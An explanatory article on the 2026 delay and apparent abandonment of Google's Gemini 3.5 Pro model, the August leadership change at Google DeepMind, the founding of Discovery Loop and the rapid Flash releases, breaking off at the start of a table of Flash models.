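# Gemini model delays and the August 2026 leadership change at Google DeepMind

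## Google DeepMind, the Gemini models and the changes of 5 August 2026

Gemini is Google's family of artificial intelligence (AI) models, and Google DeepMind is the laboratory that builds them. In May 2026 Google promised to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. The model had not come out by 5 August, when Google announced that Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, was handing its daily management to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with three colleagues to found a startup. Two of the four had been directing the technical work on Gemini.

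### The laboratory and its parent company

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, created Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind and Google Brain, two AI research groups that had worked separately until then. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million and continued to run it from London. Dean co-founded Google Brain inside Google in the United States in 2011. By the time of the merger, the launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had caught Google off guard, according to Cai in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Reuters' report on the August changes.

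In *Google DeepMind*, the announcement of the merger, Pichai and Hassabis divided the top jobs between the heads of the old groups. Hassabis became chief executive, in charge of developing Google's most capable AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis. He served both the new laboratory and Google Research, which stayed separate and continued to work on subjects such as algorithms, privacy and quantum computing. His first big project was a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. These became Gemini. In a note to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis argued that the work ahead needed greater speed and simpler decision-making.

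Google DeepMind then took in more of Google's AI teams, and by 2026 its head ran the research, the Gemini models and the Gemini app, the chatbot that runs on them. A year after the merger, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would consolidate its AI teams further. The Gemini app team moved in later, and its head, Sissie Hsiao, began reporting to Hassabis, according to Digital Watch's *Google merges Gemini with DeepMind*. Reuters reported in *Google Gemini executive Sissie Hsiao to step down* (2025) that Josh Woodward, whom the August memos call only "Josh", replaced her in April 2025.

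Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, the holding company whose largest business by far is Google. *Item 1. Business* in Alphabet's annual report for 2025 divides Google into two segments: Google Services, which includes Search, YouTube and advertising, and Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI tools to other organisations. Both segments earn money from Gemini, but Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* places the cost of developing general AI models outside them, under "Alphabet-level activities", alongside philanthropy and certain legal costs. Google DeepMind is in effect a shared supplier whose work other parts of the company sell.

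Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, uses AI to discover drugs. It spun out of DeepMind in 2021, according to AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), and Hassabis also runs it.

### Pro and Flash models

Google sells most of its general-purpose Gemini models in two lines, Pro and Flash. Pro models are larger and more capable, and the newest Pro model was Google's flagship until Gemini 4. Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper. The number in a model's name marks its generation, so Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Pro belong to the same generation. In its list of models for developers, Google recommends Gemini 3.1 Pro for complex problem-solving and coding, and advertises Gemini 3 Flash as rivaling larger models at a fraction of the cost.

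Developers pay for both by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Google's documentation, in Apidog's copy, equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. Willison's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists the May 2026 prices as $1.50 per million tokens read and $9 per million written for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those prices, reading 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, and writing 20,000 costs 48 cents on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same job would have cost 16 cents on Gemini 3 Flash, which was a third of the price of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash prices had therefore moved much closer to Pro prices before Gemini 3.5 Pro had a price.

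Larger models still have an advantage on some tasks. *Benchmarks* are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One of them, AA-Omniscience, tests knowledge by giving a model points for correct answers and deducting them for made-up ones. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026) reports a score of 23 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older but larger. Other benchmarks measure human preference. On Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the site ranks the models by their votes. In late May 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first for mathematics and 31st for coding in the same set of text comparisons. Anyone who calls a model "ahead" or "behind" therefore needs to specify the task.

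Agentic coding is the task that comes up most often in the story of Gemini 3.5 Pro. In agentic coding, the model takes on a whole job, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, rather than just writing a piece of code that a programmer asks for. It plans the work, opens and edits files, runs the program's tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours. An early wrong turn can spoil everything after it, so a model that writes good short passages of code may still do badly. Google has its own product for this work, called Antigravity. Pichai described it to investors in February 2026 as a platform for agents that plan for themselves, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*. Every step uses tokens, which makes the work lucrative for whoever supplies the model. Coding already takes up most of the industry's computing power, according to The Next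 Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (2026).

### From training to release

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a Gemini model. The model, a vast set of adjustable numbers, predicts the next token in passages from a very large body of data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model gains a broad command of language, facts and code. Cai credits a 2014 paper by Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever with establishing the idea that pre-training on more data would keep producing better systems. Vinyals and Le were among those who left Google on 5 August.

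After pre-training, developers use post-training to shape the model for particular work, for instance by showing it good answers or rewarding it when its code passes a test. The model learns much of what agentic coding requires at this stage. Repeating post-training usually costs far less than repeating pre-training, so it matters which stage a weakness comes from.

Google releases a finished model in stages. Its own employees use the model first, followed by selected outsiders, whom Google calls partners or trusted testers. At general availability, customers can use the model without being selected for a test. Google employees were already using Gemini 3.5 Pro in May, when the company said it looked forward to a release the next month, Engadget reported in *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'*. Another product from that month, an assistant named Gemini Spark, went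 to trusted testers at once and was due to reach paying US subscribers in beta a week later, according to Android Authority.

A "preview" label alone does not show that a Gemini model is still in closed testing. Google distinguishes preview versions from "stable" versions, which usually do not change, but it has sold Pro models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to developers for months under the preview label. It has also shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

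### What Google announced

Google made the changes public by posting two memos to staff, one from Pichai and one from Hassabis. The post, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, presents new roles for Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu first and Dean's departure near the end of Pichai's memo. A Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

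| Person | Before 5 August 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet; head of Isomorphic Labs |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind; Google's chief AI architect | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind; Google's chief AI architect |
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist; technical co-lead of Gemini | Co-founder and chief executive of Discovery Loop |
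| Oriol Vinyals | Vice president at Google DeepMind; technical co-lead of Gemini | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Senior fellow at Google | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Quoc Le | Google researcher and co-founder of Google Brain | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |

Hassabis gave up managing the laboratory. He wrote that he would advise Kavukcuoglu, Woodward and the other leaders from London, work with Pichai on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks), and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs. His post as chief scientist of Alphabet was newly created. An Alphabet spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would have few people reporting to him.

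Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years. He started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a program that taught itself to play Atari video games, and on WaveNet, which generates speech. In 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, to build Gemini into the company's products, and he moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. From 5 August he is in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers, and he answers only to Pichai. A week later, Cai reported in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that a Google spokesperson had told Reuters Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions.

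He did not inherit the title of chief executive, and nobody else received it. Axios reported that some employees took this as a sign that the laboratory was losing standing within Google. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a Google spokesperson disagreed, saying Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. On 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced a more concrete change at a staff meeting: several nontechnical teams would move out of the laboratory and into Google's corporate structure, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting who spoke to Cai.

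### Who led Gemini before and after

Gemini had both managers and technical leads. Hassabis was the most senior manager as chief executive, but Kavukcuoglu had overseen the development of the models for more than a year, according to five of Cai's sources. The 5 August announcement therefore changed Kavukcuoglu's title more than his job. The sources spoke anonymously, but Hassabis's memo supports their account. He wrote that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the leads, "as they have been for a while". *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) likewise described the announcement as formalising a move away from daily management that Hassabis had already begun.

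The technical leadership changed far more. Dean, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer had led the development of Gemini together until Shazeer announced in June that he was leaving for OpenAI (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). Dean and Vinyals left in August. The Next Web also counts Kavukcuoglu as a co-lead and calls him the only one still at Google, while Reuters lists only the other three. The two outlets probably differ over whether to include the executive who supervised the work. Neither memo names a successor to Dean or Vinyals. Pichai made Kavukcuoglu responsible for "all aspects of model development" in a post quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

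### Discovery Loop

In his memo, Pichai named only two people who were leaving, Dean and Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's computing infrastructure together. The startup's website, live the same day, also listed Vinyals and Le. Constantin (2026) pointed out the discrepancy within hours in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*.

Their company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business legally committed to a stated public purpose. The founders want to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, examining the result and refining the idea. They plan to run thousands of these experiments in parallel, starting with machine learning research and using the results to improve their own systems before turning to other sciences.

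Pichai described Google as a founding investor in the startup and its cloud partner, and said the two companies would also work together on a research framework for machine-learning systems. Axios' first report, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), included the investment and the cloud arrangement. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that by 2 December the startup had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet took part.

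## How the release of Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped

Google gave only one release date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, June 2026. After June, it said only that the model would come "soon" and "as soon as it's ready". The more specific claims about the schedule came from Business Insider in June, Bloomberg in July, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, in August. The table counts the delay from 30 June, the last day Google could have released the model on time.

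| Date (2026) | Event or claim | Origin | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Model in internal use, coming "next month" | Google | – |
| By 25 June | Launch moved to July | Reporting (Business Insider) | – |
| 16 July | Model "months behind schedule" | Reporting (Bloomberg) | 16 |
| 21 July | Model in testing with partners, to come when ready | Google | 21 |
| 5 August | Change of leadership, with the model still unreleased | Google | 36 |
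| 7 August | Model "silently canceled" | Reporting (SemiAnalysis) | 38 |
| 3 September | Model still "coming soon" | Google's website | 65 |
| 30 September | Announcement of a different flagship, Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 92 |

### The June promise

On 19 May, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google said twice that it planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. In his speech, published in edited form as *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) said that Google was using the model internally, that it was "showing great improvements" and that it would be coming the next month. In *Gemini 3.5*, the launch post for the new generation, Google was a little less definite, saying only that it looked forward to rolling the model out in June.

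Neither text gave an exact date or specified what kind of release Google planned. Google had sold earlier Pro models to developers under a preview label, so a preview on the last day of June would arguably have kept the promise.

The wording also suggested that the model was nearly finished, and at least one forecaster read it that way. On 18 June, FutureSearch's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026), written by a former Google employee at a forecasting company, gave 1 July as the median date, with an 80% chance of a release between 23 June and 6 August. The forecaster reasoned that Google's full releases had usually followed its announcements on stage by a couple of weeks, and added a few weeks to Pichai's "next month". On 7 August, after the window had closed without a release, the same forecaster graded the prediction a miss. The usual lag helps predict a release date when a model is ready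 and only the launch has to be arranged, but this model was not yet good enough to launch. The forecaster had noted in June that Google often announces products at I/O and ships them the following year or never, but had given that history too little weight.

By 25 June, Business Insider had reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed and that Google was now aiming for July, according to *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026), a summary of the story by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Business Insider's source said Google wanted more time to collect examples of real business use from early testers and to adjust the model. Some of those testers could already try it in Google's Antigravity and on the voting site Arena. Google was also incorporating feedback on Gemini 3.5 Flash, including complaints that it used up tokens too quickly. These reasons are consistent with a model that needed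 a few more weeks of work.

It is fair to say that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June target, because Google itself had set it. The July deadline came from an unnamed source in a news story, and Google never announced it.

### How "months behind" made sense in mid-July

Google missed its June deadline for Gemini 3.5 Pro without explaining the delay. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance, upgraded Flash model* that the company had also given no update on timing. Its newest Pro model on sale was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February.

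The public may have had a brief look at Gemini 3.5 Pro. IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reports that in July a user posted screenshots of a model with that label on Arena, a testing site. The user wrote that the model disappeared after 30 minutes, which left time for only one test, drawing an SVG image. The evidence is one person's screenshots, and even if they are genuine, a half-hour appearance on a testing site does not count as a release.

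On 16 July Bloomberg reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, mainly because Google was still trying to improve its coding. Babu wrote in a Reuters summary the same day that the story drew on ten current and former employees. In the statement Babu quotes, Google's spokesperson did not contest the delay and said the company was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners and was "productively engaged" with the US government. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* has a fuller version of the statement, which explains that this engagement concerned model testing and broader frameworks. The spokesperson did not say that the government was delaying the model.

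The word "months" makes sense if the delay is counted from I/O on 19 May, rather than from the end of June. According to PYMNTS, Bloomberg also reported that people had widely expected Google to release the model at I/O. By 16 July, 58 days, or nearly two months, had passed since 19 May, compared with 16 days since the end of June. The expectation had some basis in Google's earlier releases. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so another Pro model in May would have continued the three-month interval.

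Google had not publicly committed to launching the model at I/O. Bloomberg's sources, who were current or former employees, may have meant an internal schedule that outsiders have never seen. If so, the model could have been further behind than the public dates show. "Months behind schedule" is therefore a plausible description of the project in mid-July, but it doesn't accurately convey how badly Google had missed its public promise.

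In August, the length of the delay still depended on the starting date. When Google announced the change of leadership on 5 August, the model was 36 days late counting from 30 June (the end of the promised month), 65 days late counting from 1 June, and 78 days late counting from I/O. Anyone who called it two months late that week was in effect counting from the start of June. On 6 August, Axios repeated the phrase "months behind schedule", which again requires a starting date before 30 June. Counting from 30 June, the delay passed two months only at the end of August, reaching 62 days on the 31st.

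Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* separated Google's statements from Bloomberg's reporting more carefully than most of the coverage did. It found no entry for the model in Google's developer release notes and warned that any new date in circulation came from reporting rather than from Google.

### Google turns to Gemini 4

Google's next statement came on 21 July, when it released two Flash models and announced a third for governments and selected partners. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* said that partners were testing Gemini 3.5 Pro and that the company would make it broadly available "as soon as it's ready". The post ended by saying that Google looked forward to releasing the model "soon". Google had previously given a month for the release, but the post gave none. The same day, Axios' *Google releases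 series of new cheaper Gemini models* noted that the flagship was missing from the launch.

The post also contained the first official mention of Gemini 4. Google had begun pre-training it, in what the company called its most ambitious run yet. Any further delay to 3.5 Pro would now leave less time between its launch and its replacement by Gemini 4, and Google would have to decide whether 3.5 Pro was still worth releasing.

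On the quarterly earnings call that week, Pichai was asked how confident he was that Gemini could stay at the frontier. He admitted that Google needed to improve at coding, then turned to Gemini 4. He said Google was putting much of its computing power into making Gemini 4 competitive with the best models available when it came out. He also promised new models almost every month. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) quotes his answers at length. FutureSearch noticed that he had stopped giving dates for 3.5 Pro.

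This does not prove that Google had given up on Gemini 3.5 Pro by late July. Its chief executive had just missed one release date and had good reason not to offer another, and investors had asked about the future. But Google was now telling them to judge it by Gemini 4.

### The cancellation report

On 7 August, two days after the leadership change, SemiAnalysis went much further. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro and was promoting Gemini 4 instead. They gave no source for this statement, and the word "silently" implies that Google had not announced a cancellation.

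The SemiAnalysis article places the cancellation after a 9 July note to clients, which still called the model "upcoming". Google wrote on 21 July that partners were testing it. If both accounts are accurate, Google dropped the model in the seventeen days between 21 July and 7 August. That is possible, since the period includes the earnings call and the departure of two of Gemini's technical leads. SemiAnalysis may instead have learned of a change in priorities and described it as a cancellation. On the same day, FutureSearch referred to reports that Google had given 3.5 Pro a lower priority than Gemini 4, a milder claim that leaves room for a late release.

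The article's tone is another reason for caution about its cancellation claim. Kan and colleagues put Google's chance of ever again reaching the state of the art at zero. Less than four months later, Google DeepMind published a comparison in which Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index, the composite benchmark of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, by a point. The cancellation claim could still be true, but after such an overconfident forecast, Kan and colleagues' certainty is not a substitute for a source.

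The claim's wording changed as it spread, but the repetition adds little to the evidence. On 11 August IT之家, citing SemiAnalysis, told Chinese readers that Google "may have shelved" the model. This was weaker than the original claim, because a company can revive a shelved model. By 1 October the hedge was gone. The opening paragraph of The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) refers to "the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro" as fact and cites no source.

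Google's position in August conflicted with the report, but its clearest statement is hard to date. Logan Kilpatrick, who speaks for Google to developers on the social network X, told a user that the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and planned "to release it soon". The surviving copy of the post is undated, but one reply discusses Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came out on 21 July and had a successor by mid-August, so Kilpatrick probably wrote the post between those dates. It amounts to a denial of the report if he wrote it after 7 August; otherwise he was only repeating the 21 July announcement in nearly the same words.

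When FutureSearch checked Google's websites on 7 August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was missing from the developer catalogue, the price list and Google Cloud's lists of finished and preview models, but Google DeepMind's page for the model still had it as "coming soon". The label was still there on 3 September, when *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) described the flagship as missing in action. The label is weak evidence of a live project, because it stays up until somebody decides to remove it, but it does show that Google had not formally withdrawn the model by then.

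Prediction markets, which had already been wrong about June and July, now favoured August, and leaks pointed to a Google product event on 12 August. FutureSearch was more cautious and moved its median forecast to 20 September, with an 80% interval from 16 August to 15 December. Google did not release the model at the event or by 20 September.

### What became of the model

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, and it appears never to have announced that it was withdrawing the model or explained what happened to it. Gemini 4 appears to have superseded it. On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence, and Google made it generally available to customers two weeks later.

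Argon was a separate model from the delayed 3.5 Pro, not a new name for it. In its July post, Google described the two as parallel projects and said that partners already had access to 3.5 Pro while Gemini 4 was at the start of pre-training. Engineers may have reused data or methods from one model in the other, as they usually do between generations, but Google has not described any such reuse.

News coverage tended to conflate Gemini 3.5 Pro with Gemini 4. Geo News' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) and the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) both described Argon as a flagship that had arrived after months of delays. That is correct if "flagship" means whichever model is Google's best, since customers had by then waited three months beyond June for a new one. But Gemini 4 itself had no public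 deadline, and it launched earlier than 9to5Google had expected. In July, the site had predicted a November or December launch based on Google's past releases.

Around the time of Argon's announcement, only selected cyber defenders could use the new model. For customers who relied on the Pro line, the most recent model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google labelled a preview. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*, a post on the developer site EveryDev.ai, opens with a developer who had asked in mid-September whether Google had killed its "enterprise workhorse model".

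The "coming soon" label has since gone. By 24 November, Google DeepMind's main Gemini page presented the Gemini 4 models and did not mention 3.5 Pro. A customer quoted there describes Argon's progress over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last Pro model that outside customers could buy. The page still lists the 21 July announcement, which ends with Google saying it looks forward to releasing 3.5 Pro soon.

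## Why the Pro model was held back while Flash models shipped

Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro mainly because it fell short of the company's own coding goals, according to current and former employees who spoke anonymously to several news organisations. Google has admitted it was behind in coding, but has never given that weakness as the reason for the delay. Over the same summer, it released four of its cheaper Flash models, and the Flash line's score on one coding benchmark roughly doubled. This made the Pro model harder to release, because customers would pay more for it only if it was clearly better than Flash.

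### The coding shortfall

The main account of the problem is Bloomberg's story of 16 July, which The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* summarises at length. Bloomberg reported that Google updated Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. According to Search Engine Journal, only one of the story's ten sources reported the disappointing results.

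Neither summary specifies which stage of training used the new data, though the dates suggest post-training. Bloomberg's source knew the outcome by 16 July, about three weeks after the change, whereas pre-training a flagship model again, post-training it and testing it would normally take months. Post-training would also fit Business Insider's earlier report that Google wanted examples of real business use from early testers so that it could adjust the model. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026) inferred that development had gone through a "reset" between I/O and the missed launch. That is probably too strong if it means Google started again, since engineers can add data to a nearly finished model.

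Reuters later reported much the same problem. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two people who said Google had delayed the flagship after internal tests showed it still behind rivals "in areas such as coding". In a May podcast interview, covered in Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is 'A Bit Behind' On Agentic Coding*, Pichai had said Google also trailed in using tools, following instructions and completing long tasks. An agent that edits a large program needs all of these abilities. By Pichai's account, Gemini was already strong at producing the front end of a website in a single attempt, but it fell behind when developers gave it longer work on complex codebases.

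The Bloomberg and Reuters reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so their stories may not be independent. But Pichai publicly acknowledged the weakness in agentic coding in May and again in July. Only the claim that this weakness delayed the model depends on anonymous sources, and Google did not dispute it when Bloomberg asked for comment.

### Why a small lead over Flash was not enough

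According to Shao, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash. A candidate is a version of a model that a lab is considering for release. Engineers usually make several from the same pre-trained model by varying the data and rewards in post-training, then run the same tests on each and keep the best. Labs routinely reject some candidates, but it is less common for a company to announce a release date and then find that none is good enough.

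Shao summarizes this claim in one sentence, without saying how many candidates there were or which Flash model Google compared them with. The claim is therefore less well documented than the coding shortfall, but the two are consistent, because a change of training data that produced disappointing results would have left Google with candidates like these.

After Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, beating the old Pro model was no longer enough to justify a new one. Android Central's *Google thinks Gemini 3.5 Flash can finally make AI agents more useful* (2026) lists several benchmarks on which Google said the Flash model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, its flagship at the time. They included Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line terminal, and MCP Atlas, which tests tool use.

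A new Pro model would also have needed to justify its price. Willison expected 3.5 Pro to cost more than 3.1 Pro, which already cost a third more per token than 3.5 Flash. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that tests whether a coding agent can turn a short request into a working change to an existing program, 3.5 Flash succeeded 37% of the time. If Google had kept the old Pro price, both models used the same number of tokens, and customers reran each failed job until it succeeded, the average cost of a success would be the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A Pro model would then have needed a success rate of about 49% to match Flash on cost per success.

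A programmer's time often costs more than the tokens a model uses, and Flash would fail at some jobs however many times it was run. A Pro model that can do those jobs can be worth a much higher price. But a candidate only slightly better than Flash would complete few jobs that Flash could not, so Google would have been charging more for nearly the same results.

Serving 3.5 Pro would also have cost Google more than serving Flash. A larger model generally needs more computation per token, so the same chips could have processed more tokens with Flash. Reviewers would have compared the new flagship with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not with Flash. Google therefore had good reasons to hold back a weak candidate, even after missing its own date.

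### The shortage of coding data

In the May interview, on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, Pichai said an underlying reason for the coding gap was that Google had lacked the kind of product for outside developers that generates coding data. Programmers who use a coding agent every day leave a record of what they asked for, what the agent did and which changes they kept. A company can use these records, where its terms allow, to find its model's mistakes and train the next version. As an example of what Google had been missing, Pichai cited Anthropic's relationship with Cursor, a code editor that offered Anthropic's models.

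His remedy was Antigravity. Google announced version 2.0 as a separate desktop application at I/O, and Pichai said that internal use was doubling every week. By July, Antigravity had more than 2.4 million weekly users, Pichai told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Data from the new application could help later models more than 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June, leaving at most six weeks to use that data.

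Google had also been training models on its private code but could not release them to the public, according to an April report by the technology publication The Information, which Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) summarises. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* explains that the models contained trade secrets. Google's code also looks very different from the public code that companies typically use to train coding agents, so skills learned on one may transfer poorly to the other. The internal models could still help indirectly, for instance by speeding up the engineers who build the public ones.

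Google also could not train its models on its cloud customers' work. On the July earnings call, Pichai assured investors that customers' data and "trajectories", the step-by-step records of what their agents do, do not flow back into the models. These records show companies working on their own large programs, the kind of task he had said was difficult for Gemini. The promise helps Google sell to businesses, but it means the company has to get its training data elsewhere.

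Pichai's explanation is on the record and comes from the person best placed to know, but a lack of data is also less embarrassing for Google than a failure to pay attention. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), a DeepMind employee who had worked on training models gave a harsher explanation, that Google did not make agentic coding a priority while it was rushing to protect its search business against ChatGPT. The two explanations could both be true, because if Google neglected coding, it would also have been slow to build a product that collected coding data.

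### Rival projects inside the company

Google had several competing groups working on coding. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that leaders were anxious about falling behind Anthropic and were trying to bring some of the projects together. Its sources were unnamed current and former employees and executives. Bloomberg's July story reported that Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the Android team were all building AI coding tools for developers, and that teams from the consumer products were also involved.

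Competition between teams caused problems here, though it can also produce better ideas. The teams needed the same scarce computing power, and engineers often ran into capacity limits when they tried to use AI in their own work. Several products for the same job would also have divided the users and the data that Pichai wanted from them. Android Authority's *Google's next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026) adds that several layers of stakeholders took part in preparing a model for release.

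Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements between Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with fewer resources. Four said bureaucracy had made Google's releases slower than its rivals'. Google declined to comment on either claim.

Bureaucracy is a less convincing explanation for the delay to 3.5 Pro in particular. Google released four Flash models between May and September, the last three in six weeks, so its procedures did not stop it from releasing models quickly. Disputes over resources explain more, because they could have left Gemini weak at coding long before there was a Pro candidate to approve, and the effects would have lasted after the company changed its priorities.

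Axios cited low morale as another cause, based on interviews with six current and former Google DeepMind employees. Some were unhappy about an April agreement that allowed the US military to use Google's technology, while others were tired of feeling a step behind competitors. Google denied that morale was holding back its models and said fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Low morale could slow any project, so it does not explain why Flash kept improving while Pro stalled. Feeling behind may also have been as much a result of the delays as a cause.

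### The strike team and Brin's memo

By April, Google DeepMind had set up a "strike team" to improve Gemini's coding, led by Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran pre-training for Gemini. The team focused on long tasks, such as writing new software from scratch, in which a model has to read files and work out what the user wants. Google formed the team partly because its own researchers believed Anthropic's coding tools were better, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. Kavukcuoglu and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin were directly involved.

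Brin wrote in an internal memo that Google urgently had to close the gap in "agentic execution" and "turn our models into primary developers" of code. He also required every Gemini engineer to use the company's internal agents for complex, multi-step work. Google ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, its internal coding tool. Brin's longer-term aim was to automate much of the work of AI researchers, which he told employees might eventually be possible with a strong coding agent combined with AI that could do mathematics and run experiments.

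Google's use of AI for coding did increase. In February, its chief financial officer said about half of its code was written with AI, and Google later put the share at 75% at its cloud conference. These figures don't measure how good the tools were. Former employees told Bloomberg that some engineers also resisted using AI because they believed people still needed to write important code for it to meet Google's standards.

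All the details of the strike team's launch come from The Information's April report, so the many articles about the launch count as one source. The report is a fairly good source because it draws on three people with knowledge of the plans and quotes the memo directly. Google's spokesperson did not contest the story and instead praised the "tremendous adoption" of the internal tools.

The team did not fix the problem in time. By early July, The Information was reporting that Google had decided to reorganise the team. It was to change how Google trained its models and expand beyond coding to tasks such as creating presentations. The team, which began as a short-term group, also became a formal part of the organisation. These changes came within weeks of the disappointing data update, which suggests that Google no longer expected a quick fix.

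When Pichai announced at I/O in May that 3.5 Pro would come out the next month, Google already had an emergency team working on the weakness that would delay it. Google's leaders either expected the team to succeed within weeks or thought the model was good enough to release anyway.

### Pichai's case for a larger base model

Pichai gave investors a different kind of explanation in the question session of the 22 July call. He said the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models", and that Google would need Gemini 4 to compete at that level (Alphabet, 2026). A base model is a model at the end of pre-training. A larger one has more adjustable numbers and can generally learn more from its data, but it costs more to train and run.

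If 3.5 Pro's base model was too small, that could explain why new data in late June helped so little. Engineers can use post-training to get a model to run tests before finishing a job, for example, but they may struggle to make up for a base model that cannot keep track of a large program. A small base model would also explain why Google kept 3.5 Pro in testing without setting a new date. More work on it would have used computing power that could go to Gemini 4, which had a better chance of reaching the frontier.

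The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026) treated the remark as an acknowledgement that Google needed a more capable base model to catch up. That reading is fair, but Pichai was talking about the next frontier and did not say that the size of 3.5 Pro's base model had delayed its release. He was also answering an analyst who doubted that Gemini could remain at the frontier, and mentioning a bigger model in training was a reassuring reply.

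Flash's progress is evidence that model size was not the main obstacle in coding. The DeepSWE score Google reported rose from 37% for 3.5 Flash in May to 73.7% for 3.8 Flash in September. Google did not specify in its launch posts whether the later versions had new base models, but either way, models smaller than Pro improved quickly at this kind of work. A larger base may matter more for tasks that require broad knowledge, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept an advantage over the newer Flash model.

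### Four Flash models in 106 days

The table lists the Flash releases with their launch prices and Google's published DeepSWE scores. Google called the benchmark DeepSWE in its July post and specified version 1.1 in later ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% under both names, so the figures are probably comparable.

| Model | Release (2026) | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | DeepSWE |
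|---|---|---|---|---|
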